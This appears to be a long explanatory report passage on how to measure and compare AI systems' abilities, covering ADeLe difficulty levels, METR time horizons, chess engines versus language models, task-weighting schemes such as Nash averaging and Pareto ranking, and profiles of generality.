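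It is also unclear why level 4 in logic should equal level 4 in understanding other minds. The original scales relied on a rule of thumb that with each additional level, a tenth as many people in the world could answer the question. Romero and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ADeLe, set out to check that rule.

### How many people in the world would succeed

Romero and colleagues define the level of a question from the share of the world's population, p, that would answer it correctly:

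L = −log_B(p),

where B is the base, the number by which p is divided at each step. With B = 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, because −log₁₀(0.1) = 1. If 1% can answer it, the level is 2, and if 0.1% can, the level is 3. In a world of eight billion people, those shares are 800 million, 80 million and 8 million. A question that only one person can answer is at about level 9.9. If nobody can answer it, p is zero and the formula gives no level, so this scale has the same difficulty as percentiles with tasks that nobody can do.

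Nobody has given a test to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate how the whole world would do on questions with published human results. The questions came from five sources: the international school studies PISA and TIMSS, a public set of reasoning tests called ICAR, a two-minute reasoning test from the medical research project UK Biobank, and a set of 401 questions written to test language models. Each request included the question and its answer, a description of the people who had taken the test, and their success rate. The model had to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language.

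To check the method, the team gave the language models the results of one group, such as the younger participants, and asked them to estimate the success rate of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points for the group's own unadjusted success rate.

On TIMSS the average error was 12 to 16 points. The models' estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83, so the adjustment seems to have made the figures worse on this more varied test. The good result on ICAR came from an easier problem than the one the scale depends on. The smaller group was part of the larger one, and both had chosen to take the same test, whereas most of the world's population has taken none of the five.

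An average error in percentage points can also hide large errors in level. An overestimate of four percentage points changes the level from 0.30 to 0.27 when the true share is 50%, but from 2.0 to 1.3 when the true share is 1%. The scale is therefore most sensitive to these errors on the hard questions that matter most in testing strong AI systems.

Romero and colleagues next compared the rubric levels with the estimated shares. If the rule of thumb were right, the base would be 10 for every demand. The table gives some of the bases they found and what each implies for a question two rubric levels harder.

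| Demand | Estimated base | Fall in the share of people who succeed, over two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | about 1,000 times |
| Attention | 17 | about 290 times |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | about 45 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 26 times |
| Comprehension and expression | about 1 | almost none |
| Spatial reasoning | about 1 | almost none |

Two steps up in attention therefore change the share of people who succeed by a very different amount than two steps up in knowledge. For understanding other minds, people even seemed to do better on higher-level questions, probably because there were very few such questions. Romero and colleagues propose moving some levels up or down and writing harder questions where the scale is too flat. They left out questions that needed a picture, so their bases come from text-only questions, which may be one reason the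 result for spatial reasoning was so odd.

Once the bases are corrected, level 2 means that one person in a hundred would succeed, whatever the subject. This common unit measures rarity, though. If eight people know the name of a family's goldfish, then one person in a billion can answer a question about it, which puts the question at level 9, far above most university mathematics. The rubrics help to prevent this by limiting which questions go on the scale, but the formula alone can't distinguish something hard to learn from something that few people have had a reason to learn.

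### Hours of skilled work

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a more familiar unit: the time a skilled person takes to complete a task. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in this human time, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The model usually finishes much faster than the person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the human times come from paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average.

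METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time t and the model's horizon is h, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t/h))),

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks, β was about 0.6. A model with a one-hour horizon should then succeed at 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

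The best model's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research depends on were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons doubled every four months on METR's original chart, and that the November update added much longer tasks and found some abilities still improving exponentially. The update also included tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

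The exact number of hours depends on the workers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between workers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning a 10-hour horizon into about 4 or 23 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because changing all the human times by the same proportion would change every horizon by that proportion and leave the growth rate the same.

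The number of tasks also matters. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR then had only 14 tasks in that range.

METR's workers also start with no experience of the project and get the same instructions as the model, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A bug that takes a newcomer two hours to fix might take someone who has maintained the program for years twenty minutes. Which time to use as the task's length depends on whom the AI would replace.

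### An hour in one field and an hour in another

An hour of human work does not represent the same difficulty for AI in every job. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing tests. The models are now well over a year old, so the table is useful for comparing fields rather than for judging current abilities.

| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
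|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, software | 50 to more than 200 minutes | doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | measured by a different method | doubled about every 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | not estimated |

Time is a less useful measure of difficulty for questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos between half an hour and an hour. Extrapolating from these results, METR found that the model's success rate would fall below 50% only for videos more than 1,000 minutes long. A longer video doesn't necessarily make the question harder, because the answer may depend on the same few moments. METR therefore discards a time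 horizon if the time a task takes humans has too little effect on a model's chance of success.

Large differences also exist within a single field. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that AI systems can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read, but often failed at simple computer tasks that take a person about two minutes. Even on METR's own tasks, length leaves much of the variation in success unexplained. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. According to METR, on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

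Horizons on everyday work may be much shorter than on test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used another index of AI ability to estimate METR-style horizons, then compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from Naam's conversion, since METR hadn't measured those horizons itself. But METR also expects tests to be easier than real work, because test tasks must be cheap to run and score.

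### Chess on the three scales

Stockfish accepts only chess positions and produces moves, so it can't answer written questions, and the ADeLe rubrics cover only text. A tester could describe chess positions in words, grade the descriptions with the rubrics, and give Stockfish the same positions in its own input format. Stockfish would solve nearly all of them, including those that demand the most logical reasoning, so it would get a very high ability score for logic. But a system with that score should also be able to solve a sudoku, which Stockfish can't do.

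Success on one logical problem predicts success on another for people and, to a large extent, for language models, but not for a program that reasons only about chess. The rubrics can still describe what makes a position hard for a person, but Stockfish's success on such a position isn't evidence of a general ability.

The population scale works well for easy chess problems. If 80 million people could find a certain checkmate, the problem is at level 2. But in the positions that separate Stockfish from the world champion, the right move may be one that no human would find, which makes p zero.

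Working time does worse, because the players' clocks fix the length of a game. A game against a beginner and a game against the world champion can both take four hours, and a world championship blitz game is shorter than either, so a time horizon would rate the blitz game as the easiest of the three. Timing people on single positions would be more sensible, since hard problems usually take longer than easy ones. But we couldn't assign a human time to Stockfish's best moves, because a grandmaster might not choose them even with another week to think.

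### Proofreading and the length of the text

DanProof, a rule-based spell checker, checked all 200,000 words of the Danish newspaper text that Bick and colleagues used. A proofreader who reads 2,500 words an hour would need 80 hours to do the same. Measured by human time alone, DanProof did a job five times as long as the longest time horizon METR could measure reliably in May 2026, which was 16 hours.

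METR rules this out by requiring a task to be a coherent piece of work that nobody could easily divide into independent parts. It gives the example of solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems, which counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Eighty people could each check a different part of the newspapers in an hour, and a larger team could check single sentences in seconds, so spell checking is a very short task repeated many times.

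Under the rule, some proofreading does count as long. To notice that a character in a novel has blue eyes in chapter 2 and brown eyes in chapter 30, someone has to keep track of the whole book. Thirty readers who divided the chapters among themselves would probably miss the mistake. A spell checker can't do this work, so the rule separates two jobs that are both called proofreading.

But the horizon still depends on the pass mark. Suppose a checker misses one error per 1,000 words on average, at random. If a pass requires a perfect text, the checker has an even chance of passing at about 700 words, which take a person 17 minutes to check. If a pass allows two missed errors, that length rises to about 2,700 words, or just over an hour of a person's time, so the same checker's horizon nearly quadruples.

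ADeLe deals with length more neatly because it grades volume separately. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions, all of which must be correct. Getting them all right is harder than getting one right, but the mathematics is no more advanced. A tester could similarly grade spelling mistakes by how much understanding it takes to catch them, with "taht" near the bottom and a missing "not" near the top, then find the level at which a checker catches half the mistakes. An editor would find that level more useful than the rating "Expert", but would still need a separate measure of false alarms.

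The world population is a poor reference for spelling. About six million people speak Danish, which is less than 0.1% of humanity, so even the easiest Danish spelling question would be above level 3 with a base of 10. A science question can be calibrated by imagining it in translation, but translating a Danish spelling question would remove the word it tests.

### A thermostat never finishes

A thermostat's job has no end and produces no final answer. Self-driving software has a similar problem, and METR accepts the average time between failures as a valid measure for it. The same measure gives an absurd result for a thermostat. If a thermostat fails at random about once in ten years, it has an even chance of working for seven years without a fault. That is about 60,000 hours, more than 3,000 times METR's 16-hour limit for language models.

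METR's rule about independent parts also applies to the heater. A person controlling it manually could hand over to someone else every few minutes, and the newcomer would need to know only the setpoint and the current temperature. Keeping a room warm for seven years is therefore the same small task repeated, and the 60,000 hours measure how long the device lasts.

The other two scales have little to measure. Deciding whether 18 is less than 19 would be close to level 0 on most of the ADeLe demands, and nearly everyone could do it. Some control tasks, such as controlling an unstable fighter jet, are hard because of the speed they require, but Zhou and colleagues left out processing speed because they don't find it a very informative ability for AI. The jet task would have no level on the population scale, since p would be zero.

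### What someone still has to choose

With ADeLe, no one has to choose competitors, but someone has to define what each level means. Those definitions are easier to check than a choice of competitors, because a badly designed rubric should make poor predictions on new questions. The check works only for systems that attempt many kinds of question. If a program only plays chess, a prediction about its logical reasoning can't be tested on other tasks.

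Calibrating to the whole world prevents testers from choosing a convenient population, which answers much of the objection's fourth premise. Levels could still change, however. If every school began to teach chess, more people would find the checkmate, and the problem would drop from level 2 towards level 1. For most specialised work, such as reading X-rays, the level would also depend mainly on how many people had trained for it.

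Working time has the best claim to be a unit that matters outside the test, since employers already pay for hours of programming and bookkeeping. But "a two-hour horizon", like "Expert", is incomplete without the field, the workers and the success rate. A complete version would be "a 50% chance of success at software tasks that take an experienced contractor two hours". Even then, comparing horizons in different fields only compares amounts of human labour. METR found horizons up to 100 times shorter for using a computer than for writing software, which is strong evidence that equal labour doesn't mean equal difficulty for a machine.

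A narrow system can still have a difficulty scale of its own. A tester could report the subtlest kind of error that a spell checker usually catches, or the largest sudden loss of heat after which a controller keeps an oven within two degrees of its setpoint. Either result would help a buyer more than a level would, and neither requires a reference population. The first would be a grade on a spelling rubric and the second a number of kilowatts, so the buyer could compare two spell checkers or two controllers, but not a spell checker with a controller.

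## Specialised and general systems on one scale

A spell checker and a chess engine cannot compete with each other, because neither can attempt the other's task. A general language model can attempt both, so a tester can compare it directly with each of them. Each comparison, if limited to one task, is no harder than comparing two chess engines.

### General models against specialised programs

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) rated several language models on the scale used by Lichess, a chess website. Each model played 32 games against eight chess engines of different strengths. The best general models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers also entered Queen, a small language model they built around a neural network from Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine.

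In the table of ratings, the figure for Leela's network comes from a news article, Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026).

| Player | Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network, without search | 2,987 |
| Median grandmaster | 2,730 |
| Queen | 2,697 |
| Median FIDE Master (two titles below grandmaster) | 2,470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 |

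At these ratings, Gemini's expected score against Leela's network is about 1%, and Leela is stronger still when it searches ahead. The ratings are based on only 32 games each, so they could be wrong by 100 points or more, but the gap is nearly 800. Google and OpenAI both had newer models by mid-October 2026, and those may well play better.

Part of the gap comes from how often each system makes mistakes. Bhaskar and colleagues counted a move as a mistake if it cut the player's expected win rate by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice. On 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini made a mistake 11% of the time and Queen 3%. At those rates, Gemini would make about four mistakes in a 40-move game and Queen about one.

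Specialised programs are also well ahead at StarCraft, a video game in which players build armies and fight. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave language models an hour each to write a program to play the game. The programs from the best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people. The time limit partly explains this result.

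General and specialised systems are much closer in grammar correction, where Karpo and Chernodub found that a well-instructed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same as the best model trained specifically for the task. So a general system may be far behind a specialised one at one task and almost level with it at another.

Two systems can always be ranked or tied at one task, but three can form a circle in which each beats the next, as KataGo, amateur Go players and KataGo's attacker do. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes another circle among three ordinary Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another in 70% of games, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first in 60% of games.

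### Who earns the rating when a model uses an engine

A general model can play chess by choosing moves itself, by sending each position to Stockfish and playing the reply, or by writing a new engine. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) tested engines that AI coding agents had written, and the strongest was rated about 2,096. That is close to Gemini's 2,201, although *Mixture of Masters* (2026) warns that ratings from different papers on chess-playing language models cannot be fairly compared.

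A model that sends every position to Stockfish plays as well as Stockfish. Whether the model deserves a Superhuman rating for this depends on whether Stockfish counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, and point out that the human brain has modules too. Developers often don't disclose how their systems work, and the parts may be hard to separate. A test of the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the product performs in use.

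Burnell and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of testing AI systems with tools. A model would seem to become more intelligent when someone gave it better tools, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its searching rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues therefore want the people an AI is compared with to have the same tools.

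For chess, that rule removes the model's advantage, because a beginner with Stockfish can copy its moves. The comparison then no longer measures chess skill.

It is hard to divide the credit for Queen's play between its two parts. Bhaskar and colleagues took an early version of Queen, rated 1,782, and replaced Leela's network with a written list of the pieces and their squares. The altered version lost all 32 games, which gave it a rating of 514. Novaknown applies that figure to the finished Queen, but the researchers tested the replacement only in the early version.

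The early version needed both Leela's network and the training that taught the language model to read it. Its rating fell to 514 without the network, and also when the network was kept but that training was left out. If each part is judged by the drop when it is removed, both get credit for the same 1,268 points.

In positions with at least five good moves, the finished Queen chose a different move from the network 54% of the time, so it doesn't simply copy the network. It plays 290 rating points worse than the network does alone, but it can explain its moves in English, an ability that a chess rating doesn't measure.

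In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general models had designed new proteins using reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, some of the designs (about 11%, according to UA.News) appeared to bind to their targets, as intended. But specialised biology models had helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so to find out what the general model added, a tester would need to know how often the specialised models succeed at the same targets without it.

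Which parts of a system to include in a rating depends on what the rating is for. Someone buying a chess tutor that uses Stockfish needs a rating for the whole product. But an evaluator who wants to know whether the tutor's underlying model could learn a newly invented board game should test the model without Stockfish, which would be useless for that game.

A company could give any chatbot a Superhuman rating at chess by adding Stockfish, but it couldn't easily build a general system that way. It would need a specialist for each of a great many tasks and a way to choose between them. Even then, the bundle would fail at any task that none of its specialists covered, whereas a general system could learn the task.

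### How the number of chess tasks changes an average

The simplest way to combine scores from several tasks into one number is to average them. Suppose a general system scores 0.6 at each of chess, spelling and control, while a chess engine scores 1 at chess and 0 at the other two. The general system's average is 0.6 and the engine's is 0.33, so the general system is well ahead.

But a tester could count standard, rapid, blitz and Fischer random chess as separate tasks. The table shows the resulting averages if each system scores equally well on all four.

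| Tasks in the average | General system | Chess engine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 chess, 1 spelling, 1 control | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 2 chess, 1 spelling, 1 control | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 chess, 1 spelling, 1 control | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 chess, 1 spelling, 1 control | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The systems tie when the test includes three kinds of chess, and the engine wins when it includes four, though neither system has changed. The engine's average is the share of the tasks that are chess, so it leads whenever that share is above 60%. A tester would get the same result by keeping chess as one task and giving it a weight of two thirds. Deciding what counts as one task therefore also determines how much weight each skill gets.

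### Legg and Hutter's sum over all tasks

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they proposed adding up a system's results in every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment is a task with its own rules and rewards. Their measure of the intelligence of a system π is

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

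V(π, μ) is the system's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. Balduzzi and colleagues also think the measure may give too much weight to the simplest tasks. The rules of chess fit into a short program, but a program that tests English spelling needs a long list of words. If the spelling program is even 100 bits longer than the chess program, spelling has practically no weight compared with chess, though far more people need to spell.

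A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the machine chosen to run it, which theorists call the reference machine. A chess program might take thousands of instructions on one machine but a single built-in instruction on another.

The next table uses the same two systems and made-up lengths of a few bits. On the first machine, chess takes 5 bits and has a weight of 1/32. The second machine has chess built in, so chess takes 1 bit and has a weight of 1/2. The other two tasks each take one bit more than on the first machine.

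| | Control | Spelling | Chess | General system's total | Engine's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 2 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Second machine | 3 bits | 4 bits | 1 bit | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The general system has eight times the engine's total on the first machine but a lower total on the second.

Switching reference machines changes every program length by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters little in many other uses of program length. Here the length is an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any system a computer can run, some reference machine brings the system's score as close to the maximum as anyone likes. This applies to Stockfish, and even to a program that does nothing.

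A defender of the measure could insist on a simple, natural machine, which would rule out one with chess built in. They would then have to say what makes a machine natural. That choice seems more abstract than deciding how many kinds of chess to count, but it affects the result in the same way.

### A remedy for duplicated tasks

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted an average that doesn't change when someone adds a copy of a task. They point out that tasks can look different and still test the same skill. Their method, Nash averaging, finds the weights for the average by treating the evaluation as a game between two players.

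The first player picks a system and the second picks a task, and either can choose at random with any probabilities. The first player tries to maximise the system's score on the task, and the second tries to minimise it. The probabilities in the second player's best mix of tasks become the task weights. If several mixes are equally good, the method uses the most even one.

The game has a simple solution for three specialists. A chess engine scores 1 at chess, a spell checker scores 1 at spelling and a controller scores 1 at control, and each scores 0 at the other two tasks. If the second player picked any task more than a third of the time, the first player would gain by picking the specialist in that task. The second player's best mix is therefore to pick each task a third of the time, which gives every system an average score of 1/3.

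Adding a second kind of chess raises the engine's simple average over the four tasks to 0.5 and lowers the other two systems' averages to 0.25. With Nash averaging, the two kinds of chess share one third of the weight, so all three systems still average 1/3.

The method also keeps the engine from overtaking the general system that scores 0.6 at everything. The first player can guarantee 0.6 by picking the general system. To stop the engine from scoring higher, the second player must keep the total weight on chess at or below 60%. Adding any number of extra kinds of chess can therefore bring the engine level with the general system at most.

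When Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to Atari results in 2018, people tied with the best programs. Other researchers had been reporting average scores for programs that were far above the human score. The results differ because, in Nash averaging, a second player chooses games at which the programs are weak, so very high scores at other games count for little.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) identifies three problems with Nash averaging. The method needs scores that are comparable between tasks, so it doesn't settle whether 0.6 at chess equals 0.6 at spelling. It can give many tasks no weight, so that a few hard ones decide the result. It can also be very sensitive to which systems are compared.

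The last problem is that whether two tasks count as duplicates depends on which systems are compared. The method treats standard and blitz chess as duplicates only if every system in the comparison does equally well at both. Adding a program that plays blitz much better than standard chess could make them two separate tasks.

Lanctot and colleagues also object to the aim of preventing copies of a task from affecting the rating, because a tester then can't repeat a task to show that it is more important. A law firm that needs a proofreader may want spelling to count ten times as much as chess, but listing spelling ten times would have no effect.

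One proposal is to treat each task as a voter that ranks the systems. The example given is a sports contest with five events, including cycling, basketball and synchronised swimming. Each event contributes only an order of finish, so nobody has to convert cycling times into basketball scores. The tester decides openly how many votes each task has.

But voting ignores the size of a win, which can make it more sensitive to duplicates than an average. In the example with the general system and the engine, spelling and control each count as one vote for the general system, and each kind of chess counts as one vote for the engine. With three kinds of chess, the engine wins by three votes to two, whereas the averages were tied.

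The two approaches are closely related. Maximal lotteries, the voting method that Lanctot and colleagues favour, also solves a two-player game. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that Nash averaging is a rediscovery of this older method, extended from votes to scores. Lanctot and colleagues prefer votes partly because tasks rarely have a common unit.

### An order that needs no weights

A tester can avoid weights by using a stricter rule, which ranks one system above another only if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. Economists call this Pareto dominance. Adding a copy of a task never changes the result, and the scores don't need a common unit because the rule compares them only within each task.

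A new version of Stockfish that beats the old one ranks above it, since neither can do anything but play chess. But the rule does not rank the general system and the engine from the earlier example, because the engine is better at chess and the general system is better at spelling. For the same reason, neither Stockfish nor a spell checker ranks above the other.

A general system with the engine attached would score 1 at chess and 0.6 at the other two tasks, so it ranks above both the general system and the engine alone under any weighting of the tasks. For a buyer who can have both, this may matter more than whether the engine or the general system is better.

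General systems, too, often don't rank above or below one another. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), language models played chess, poker and Werewolf without tools. In Werewolf, players with secret roles try to persuade and deceive one another. The table gives the results for the eight models that played all three. The chess ratings use the researchers' own scale, and the poker scores are average winnings per 100 hands, measured in big blinds, a standard forced bet.

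| Model | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | −15 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,297 | 6 | −0.36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 47 | −1.12 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 27 | −5.28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19 | −5.23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −95 | −6.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 18 | −1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 13 | −3.67 |

GPT-5.2 ranks above GPT-5 mini because it is better at all three games: chess, poker and Werewolf. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro can't be ranked against each other, because Gemini is better at chess and Werewolf but did worse at poker, where it lost money. This rule ranks only 12 of the 28 possible pairs, whereas chess results alone would have ranked all eight models.

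Tiny differences can also prevent a ranking. Grok 4 is clearly better than Grok 4.1 Fast at chess and poker but 0.05 behind at Werewolf, far less than the margin of error. A sensible tester would treat the Werewolf result as a tie and rank Grok 4 higher.

The rule also needs a score for tasks that a system can't attempt, and zero isn't always the right one. If someone connected Stockfish to the poker game, it would reply with chess moves, which are illegal in poker. Game Arena treats repeated illegal actions as a check or a fold, so Stockfish would lose at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands, while GPT-5 mini lost 95. Only Werewolf, where players have to talk, might keep Stockfish from ranking above GPT-5 mini.

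Adding tasks usually leaves more pairs of systems unranked, because two systems that each win one task stay unranked however many tasks a tester adds. Leike and Hutter proved that if the list contains every environment a computer could simulate, no system ranks above any other. For any system, there is an environment that rewards only what that system does, much like the task of copying a broken spell checker. The rule is useful only for a fairly short list of tasks that someone has a reason to care about.

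### Whether intelligence fits on a single line

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) rejects a scale used in many discussions of AI, with narrow systems at the bottom, human-level AI in the middle and superintelligence at the top. A chess engine ranks below people on this scale, even though it beats all of them at chess, because it can do so little else.

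They say that building the scale properly would require someone to list the types of task, give each a weight and combine the scores. The result might be an intelligence level of 3.56, but another equally plausible list would produce a very different number. They also consider human abilities a strange standard for all intelligence, since a dolphin could just as well judge people by how they perform in the sea.

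A single number would be less arbitrary if abilities rose and fell together, because almost any list of tasks would then put systems in about the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that abilities do this even in people. They note that language models score higher than the average person on IQ tests but lack some of the abilities that people with the same score usually have. Abilities are most uneven in narrow systems, so the choice of weights affects their ratings most.

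A comparison can still be reliable even if the weights are arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". In the worked example, the general system scores higher than the engine unless chess has more than 60% of the weight. If the list covered 100 skills and the general system scored 0.6 at all of them, chess would still need more than 60% of the weight for the engine to lead, and hardly anyone would defend that. A tester could publish this break-even weight alongside the average so that readers can judge whether a reasonable person could disagree with the ranking.

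A forum post, *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, makes a similar complaint about charts that put people and AI on one line. Its author asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401, although the same model could program and write in dozens of languages. Several replies defended the charts. One commenter reported that a newer model, o3, met the 269-word target. Another expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, which would make a single line good enough to show the trend.

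That defence is reasonable for the two ends of the line. If a system is better than people at everything on the list, every choice of weights puts it ahead. The line is least useful in between, where a system is ahead at some tasks and behind at others, as a chess engine always will be.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether people are general. They ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is "actually any good at chess", and answer no. An ordinary computer can play far better, so they argue that Carlsen is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess.

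How good Carlsen is at chess depends on the comparison group. He is at the top among people but would be near the bottom among modern engines. Goldfeder and colleagues say he is bad by any objective metric, but the obvious one, distance from perfect play, isn't available for chess. Being worse than engines at chess also doesn't make people less general. A person who plays chess, proofreads letters and drives a car is more general than Stockfish, even if a different specialised program beats them at each task.

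Goldfeder and colleagues also report an objection from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who says the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, meaning success in all possible environments. In his view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

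Their reply is strong, because unlimited resources make the standard too easy to meet. A program that tried every possible program would eventually find one that plays chess well, although this might take far longer than the age of the universe. But Hassabis is right that generality can refer to what a system can learn, not just what it can already do. Carlsen had to learn chess, and he could have spent those years learning something else.

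In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. He argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill at one task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. If one program reaches a chess rating after 100 games and another needs 10 million to reach the same rating, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

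Goldfeder and colleagues propose a similar measure, the speed with which a system learns new tasks, but reject human intelligence as the benchmark. They expect specialised systems to keep winning at individual tasks, because a system that spreads limited resources over many tasks has less for each. They argue that the AI that folds proteins should not also be the one that folds laundry. Chess fits this expectation, but Gemini's results in grammar correction suggest that a specialised system's lead can be very small when the task relies on knowledge that a general model already has.

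Measuring how quickly systems learn new tasks would separate a general system from Stockfish much better than measuring skill does. The tasks would still need weights, however, because one system may learn board games quickly and languages slowly while another does the reverse. Their ranking would then depend on how many of the new tasks are games.

### Degrees of generality and profiles

Another approach is to report breadth separately from skill. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* replaces DeepMind's two values, narrow and general, with five degrees of breadth, plus a zero for systems that can't do any task.

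| Degree | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| G.1 | one task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to similar tasks |
| G.2 | a set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| G.3 | several kinds of task that need different abilities, such as language and logic |
| G.4 | most kinds of human mental task |
| G.5 | all human mental tasks |

AlphaGo is at G.1 because it plays only Go. AlphaZero plays Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, so it would presumably be at G.2. The original scale calls both narrow, so the degrees add useful detail, but the degrees also depend on how finely someone divides tasks. If slow and fast Go counted as two related tasks, AlphaGo might also qualify for G.2.

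Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a system's generality separately from its other properties. They give AlphaGo a 3 for autonomy, because it chooses moves without help but people have to start and supervise its games. They rate its effect on the world 1, since it can change only the position on a Go board, and the complexity of its goals 2. They want to help people decide what oversight a system needs, and averaging the ratings would hide the properties that matter for that decision.

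Burnell and colleagues similarly propose a profile that gives a system's percentile separately for each of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

The paper describes a system above the human median in all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real situations, and one below it in any faculty as likely to struggle in some. Because a strength in one faculty can't make up for a weakness in another, this standard needs no weights between faculties. It resembles the Pareto rule, with the median person in each faculty as the competitor.

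Each faculty still needs weights. A score for reasoning has to combine several tests, and a tester who included four chess problems and one logic puzzle would favour systems good at chess. Burnell and colleagues suggest that statistical models might combine the tests better than a simple total. They also ask for tests with varied formats, which should make it harder for one kind of question to dominate.

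A profile suits a general system better than a narrow one. Stockfish's profile would contain almost no results, because Stockfish can't take tests of memory for events or social understanding. The profile would show that Stockfish is narrow, but not that it is the best of these systems at chess.
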